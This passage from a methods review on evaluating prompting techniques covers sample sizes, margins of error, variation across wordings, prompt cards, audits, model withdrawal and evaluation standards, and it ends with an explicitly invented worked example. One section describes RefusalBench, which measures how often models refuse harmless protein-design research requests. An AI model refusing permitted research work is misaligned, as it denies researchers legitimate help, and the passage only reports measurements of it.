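A pilot study can estimate d, which is often larger than people expect because outcomes also differ between runs of the same prompt. In Liu and Han's tests of programming agents, rerunning an agent without any changes gave a different outcome on 13% of the hardest tasks.

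Many published comparisons are too small by this standard. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so if two prompts disagree on 20% of them, a single run of each can reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more. Repeated runs help. Under Miller's assumptions, which imply more disagreement, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference on a test of this size from 13.2 points to 7.5.

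Correcting for multiple comparisons raises the number of questions needed. With ten comparisons, each must be significant at the 0.5% level, which raises the factor of 7.85 to 13.3. The example then needs about 3,300 questions instead of 2,000.

The formula also assumes the questions are independent. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the usual one. Rewordings create the same problem, because 12 versions of 50 questions contain much less information than 600 different questions. *A Calibrated Instrument* therefore treats each question and all its rewordings as one unit. It also cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that typical standard errors in language model evaluations are 40–60% too small. The real margins of error would then be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as reported.

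Adding questions can't remove the uncertainty that comes from wording. Suppose a technique's gain varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 3 points. A test of a single wording then estimates the technique's average gain with a margin of about ±6 points, even with a million questions. Applying the same reasoning to wordings, a researcher would need about 18 of them (7.85 × 3² / 2²) to detect an average gain of 2 points. Few studies that recommend a technique have tested nearly that many, so most of them show only how particular prompts perform.

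### Practices that would catch some of the mistakes

Shah's procedure in *From Prompt Engineering to Prompt Science with Humans in the Loop* is for researchers who use a model to label or generate text. It has four phases:

1. Build a first version of the system with any reasonable prompt.
2. Have at least two people independently judge a sample of the outputs, discuss their disagreements and revise the criteria until they agree well enough.
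3. Revise the prompt until the same people agree that enough of its outputs meet those criteria.
4. Optionally, have different people check random outputs from new data.

In one demonstration, a model had to reword questions without changing their meaning. The two judges needed three rounds to settle what counted as relevant and varied. About half of the outputs then met the criteria, and after two more rounds of changes to the prompt, at least 80% did.

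Settling the criteria first would reveal when a researcher lowers the standard to match what the model can do, and a second judge would notice when one person reads a category in a peculiar way. But the people who revise the prompt also judge it, and they stop once it passes, so the final percentage may be too high. The optional fourth phase is the main protection against this and should be required for published results. Shah estimates that the procedure costs at least three times as much as ordinary prompt engineering, but doesn't test whether it produces more accurate labels than one careful researcher would.

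Caut and colleagues propose prompt cards, which are structured summaries based on the "model cards" that developers publish with their models. A prompt card has sections for the exact model, the intended use, the data, the solved examples and other context, and the arrangement of the prompts. Their example card describes a system that turns football statistics into a description of a player, and it includes a warning that the data is too old for professional scouting.

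A good card would show readers if the model version was unnamed or an example gave away the answer. But the proposed format omits the model card's sections on metrics and evaluation data, which readers need to judge a claimed gain. None of its ten sections is meant for prompts that the researchers tried and rejected, so a complete card could still describe a prompt that did best by chance.

*PEDAL* (Kahveci, 2026) describes an archive for prompts used in science teaching and research. Each version of a prompt can get a DOI, the permanent identifier that journals give to articles, and old versions can't change, so other researchers can cite and rerun the exact text. The version history also gives at least a rough idea of how many attempts preceded the final prompt.

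The archive's scoring is less convincing. Only a language model judges the prompts' outputs, and the public page shows the highest-scoring version by default. The archive therefore selects prompts by score, and the permanent identifier may make an inflated score look more authoritative.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) used stricter controls to measure how often 19 models refuse research requests about protein design. It used one system prompt throughout and ran each of its 141 test prompts five times. The researchers fixed the test prompts under a label in their version-control system before evaluating any model, so a test prompt rewritten after they saw which models refused it would be detectable. A timestamp from an outside registry would be stronger, because researchers can move a label in their own repository.

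Freezing the prompts also doesn't show whether the choices made beforehand were neutral. Weidener and colleagues decided to use a system prompt partly because refusals of harmless requests varied more between models in pilot runs without one. They then tried four other system prompts on 36 of the requests with five models. The ranking of the providers stayed the same, but refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 points for the Anthropic models and by 27 to 87 points for the others. The ranking is therefore much more reliable than the refusal rate of any single non-Anthropic model.

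### A ranking that didn't survive its own audit

A researcher who publishes every prompt can still leave out choices that affect the result. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) audited their own study, which gave eight open models the same prompts repeatedly and asked them to list the rules and conditions in each prompt. The study ranked the models by how closely their repeated lists agreed, with scores ranging from 0.39 to 0.96, where 1 means identical.

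Sarkar resampled the prompts 10,000 times to see how often each model kept its rank. The bottom model kept its rank in 99% of the usable samples and the one above it in 86%, but the top two kept theirs in only 68% each, and the middle four in 27% to 48%. The top model's score came from only three prompts, compared with 22 for the runner-up. The test is strict, since a model fails it by moving a single place, but the table clearly wasn't enough to identify the best model.

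Several results also depended on analysis choices that the study had not documented.

| Undocumented choice | Effect on the results |
|---|---|
| Which measurement to keep when a model had been tested on the same prompt more than once | Four of the eight models' scores changed, and the share of perfect agreement was 27.6% or 20.5% |
| Whether a tolerance of 0.05 meant 5% of the average or 0.05 of a listed item | Results settled down early in 80 or 50 of 98 cases |
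| A 60-second limit on each reply | The program logged slower models as unreachable |

An earlier version of the study called two companies' models "structurally inaccessible", but Sarkar withdrew that finding because the time limit was a likely cause. Of the seven claims and assumptions in the audit, only one, that the bottom model was the least consistent, remained well supported.

The audit shows that such problems can be hard to see from outside. Both ways of merging the measurements were reasonable, and a reader of the original table would have had no reason to ask which one Sarkar had used. Sarkar recommends stating such rules, rerunning the analysis under the alternatives and publishing the raw outputs. A single audit of a small study on an unusual task can't show how common these problems are, and Sarkar doesn't claim that it does.

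### When the model changes or disappears

Sarkar took the measurements between May 30 and June 11, 2026. On July 15, the company that hosted the models withdrew four of the eight. By mid-August, the service no longer offered 10 of the 15 models named in the study. Because the models were open, other people could still run copies of some of them, though perhaps not with the same settings. Outsiders can't run copies of a closed model. Sarkar cites Johnson and Obradovich, who could no longer rerun the prompts from their published study after OpenAI withdrew the model.

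Once a model is no longer available, nobody can test another wording on it, repeat a run, add held-out questions or run a fairer baseline. If the researchers saved the raw outputs, others can still apply a different scoring rule, recalculate the margins of error and look for mistakes. Sarkar could do most of the audit without new runs because the study had kept 293 raw outputs.

Once a model is no longer available, some claims about it are easier to check than others. A proof it produced can still be checked, and still shows that the model could produce it, provided the record of how it did so is trustworthy. A claim that one prompt beat another on that model can't be retested, so readers have to rely on the original report. A claim about a prompting technique can still be tested on new models, but if the technique fails on them, the original gain may still have been real.

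A company can also change a model without changing its name, which is harder to detect. Such an update is one possible reason GPT-4o did worse in Rudyk and colleagues' study than in an earlier one on the same tasks, but outsiders have no way to check. Two companies may also serve the same model with different limits on text length, or in a compressed form that performs worse. The network's guide therefore advises testers to record the provider and compare early results with published scores.

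Publishing the prompt is not enough to let others repeat an experiment. *From Prompting to Engineering* (De Martino, Broccia and colleagues, 2026) lists other information that may be necessary, including the system prompt, the earlier conversation, the model version, the temperature, any retrieved documents and hidden tool use. Users of commercial chatbots usually can't see all of this.

### Official standards, and whether researchers follow them

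Official guidance has appeared only recently. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST released a draft of voluntary practices for testing language models on benchmarks and asked for comments by the end of March. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". In February, NIST published a report on statistical models for measuring uncertainty in benchmark scores, illustrated with 22 language models and three benchmarks. The UK's AI Security Institute has a checklist for its own experiments that covers the baseline, pilot studies and leaks from test data.

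The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science followed in July 2026 and is the most directly relevant to prompting. It tells testers to record every change to a prompt, the reason for it and its effect, including for settings they later drop. It also calls for repeated trials, margins of error and calculating how many questions to use, and describes preregistration as best practice. But it is written for organizations that test models for governments and businesses, so people who invent prompting techniques may never read it. It also leaves agents and the interpretation of results to other documents.

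Academic standards are developing field by field. Sarkar cites guidelines written by Baltes and colleagues, and accepted by the journal *Empirical Software Engineering*, for software engineering research with language models. One guideline is that researchers should publish full records of their exchanges with the model.

These documents are so new that there is little direct evidence of whether people follow them, and the evidence on earlier practice is discouraging. According to *evalci*, evaluations have largely reported scores without error bars. De Martino and colleagues write that studies of prompting in software engineering differ so much in their tasks, models, measures and reporting that results are hard to compare or combine. This is the informed opinion of six workshop participants, not a survey finding. Sarkar cites a 2025 study by Angermeir and colleagues, who found that withdrawn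 models made published work in the same field harder to reproduce.

RefusalBench shows that a small team can follow much of the advice. Putting equal effort into the baseline is probably the harder requirement, because it costs money, can make the new technique look worse, and is difficult for a reviewer to check. Journals could at least ask authors how many prompts they tried for each side of a comparison.

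### One invented claim, tested

Suppose a blog post claims that telling a model to list the units of every quantity before solving a physics problem raises its accuracy from 71% to 78%. The author tried 20 wordings of this instruction on 100 questions with one model, ran each wording once, and compared the best with a single plain prompt.

Picking the best of 20 equally good prompts on 100 questions produces a false gain of about 4.3 points if the prompts' scores correlate at 0.75. Chance would also affect the plain prompt's score. Even if the instruction did nothing, the author would see a gain of 7 points or more about 15% of the time. The post is therefore weak evidence that the instruction works, though it is a good reason to run a proper test.

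For that test, five people each write a plain prompt and a copy that includes their own version of the instruction. The researchers register all ten prompts, choose four models from different companies, and decide that a gain under 2 points isn't worth having. Pilot runs suggest that the two prompts in a pair produce different results on 10% of questions. With four comparisons, each must be significant at the 1.25% level, so the 7.85 in the formula becomes 11.15 and the test needs about 2,800 new questions. Averaging over five pairs of prompts should make the test slightly more precise than that calculation assumes. The whole test takes 112,000 answers.

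Here are the invented results, with accuracy in percent. The margin of error on each change, corrected for the four comparisons, is ±1.2 points.

| Model | Plain prompts | With the instruction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the model in the blog post) | 71.0 | 73.4 | +2.4 |
| B | 78.2 | 78.5 | +0.3 |
| C | 64.9 | 67.6 | +2.7 |
| D (a reasoning model) | 90.3 | 89.9 | −0.4 |

The instruction helps Models A and C, although the true gain for either could be below the 2 points the researchers wanted. For Models B and D, the results rule out a gain of 2 points. Five versions of the instruction added 1.5, 2.0, 2.4, 2.9 and 3.2 points for Model A, so its gain doesn't depend on one particular wording. Model D may gain nothing because it already keeps track of units in its reasoning, but that explanation needs a separate test because Model B isn't a reasoning model and doesn't gain either.

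The answers with the instruction are 30% longer. To find out whether listing units is a good use of the extra text, the researchers would have to compare it with plain prompting that uses the same number of tokens, for example by asking for a check of the calculation. Until then, they can claim that listing units first improves accuracy on physics problems of this kind by roughly 1 to 4 points in two of the four models tested, with 30% more output.
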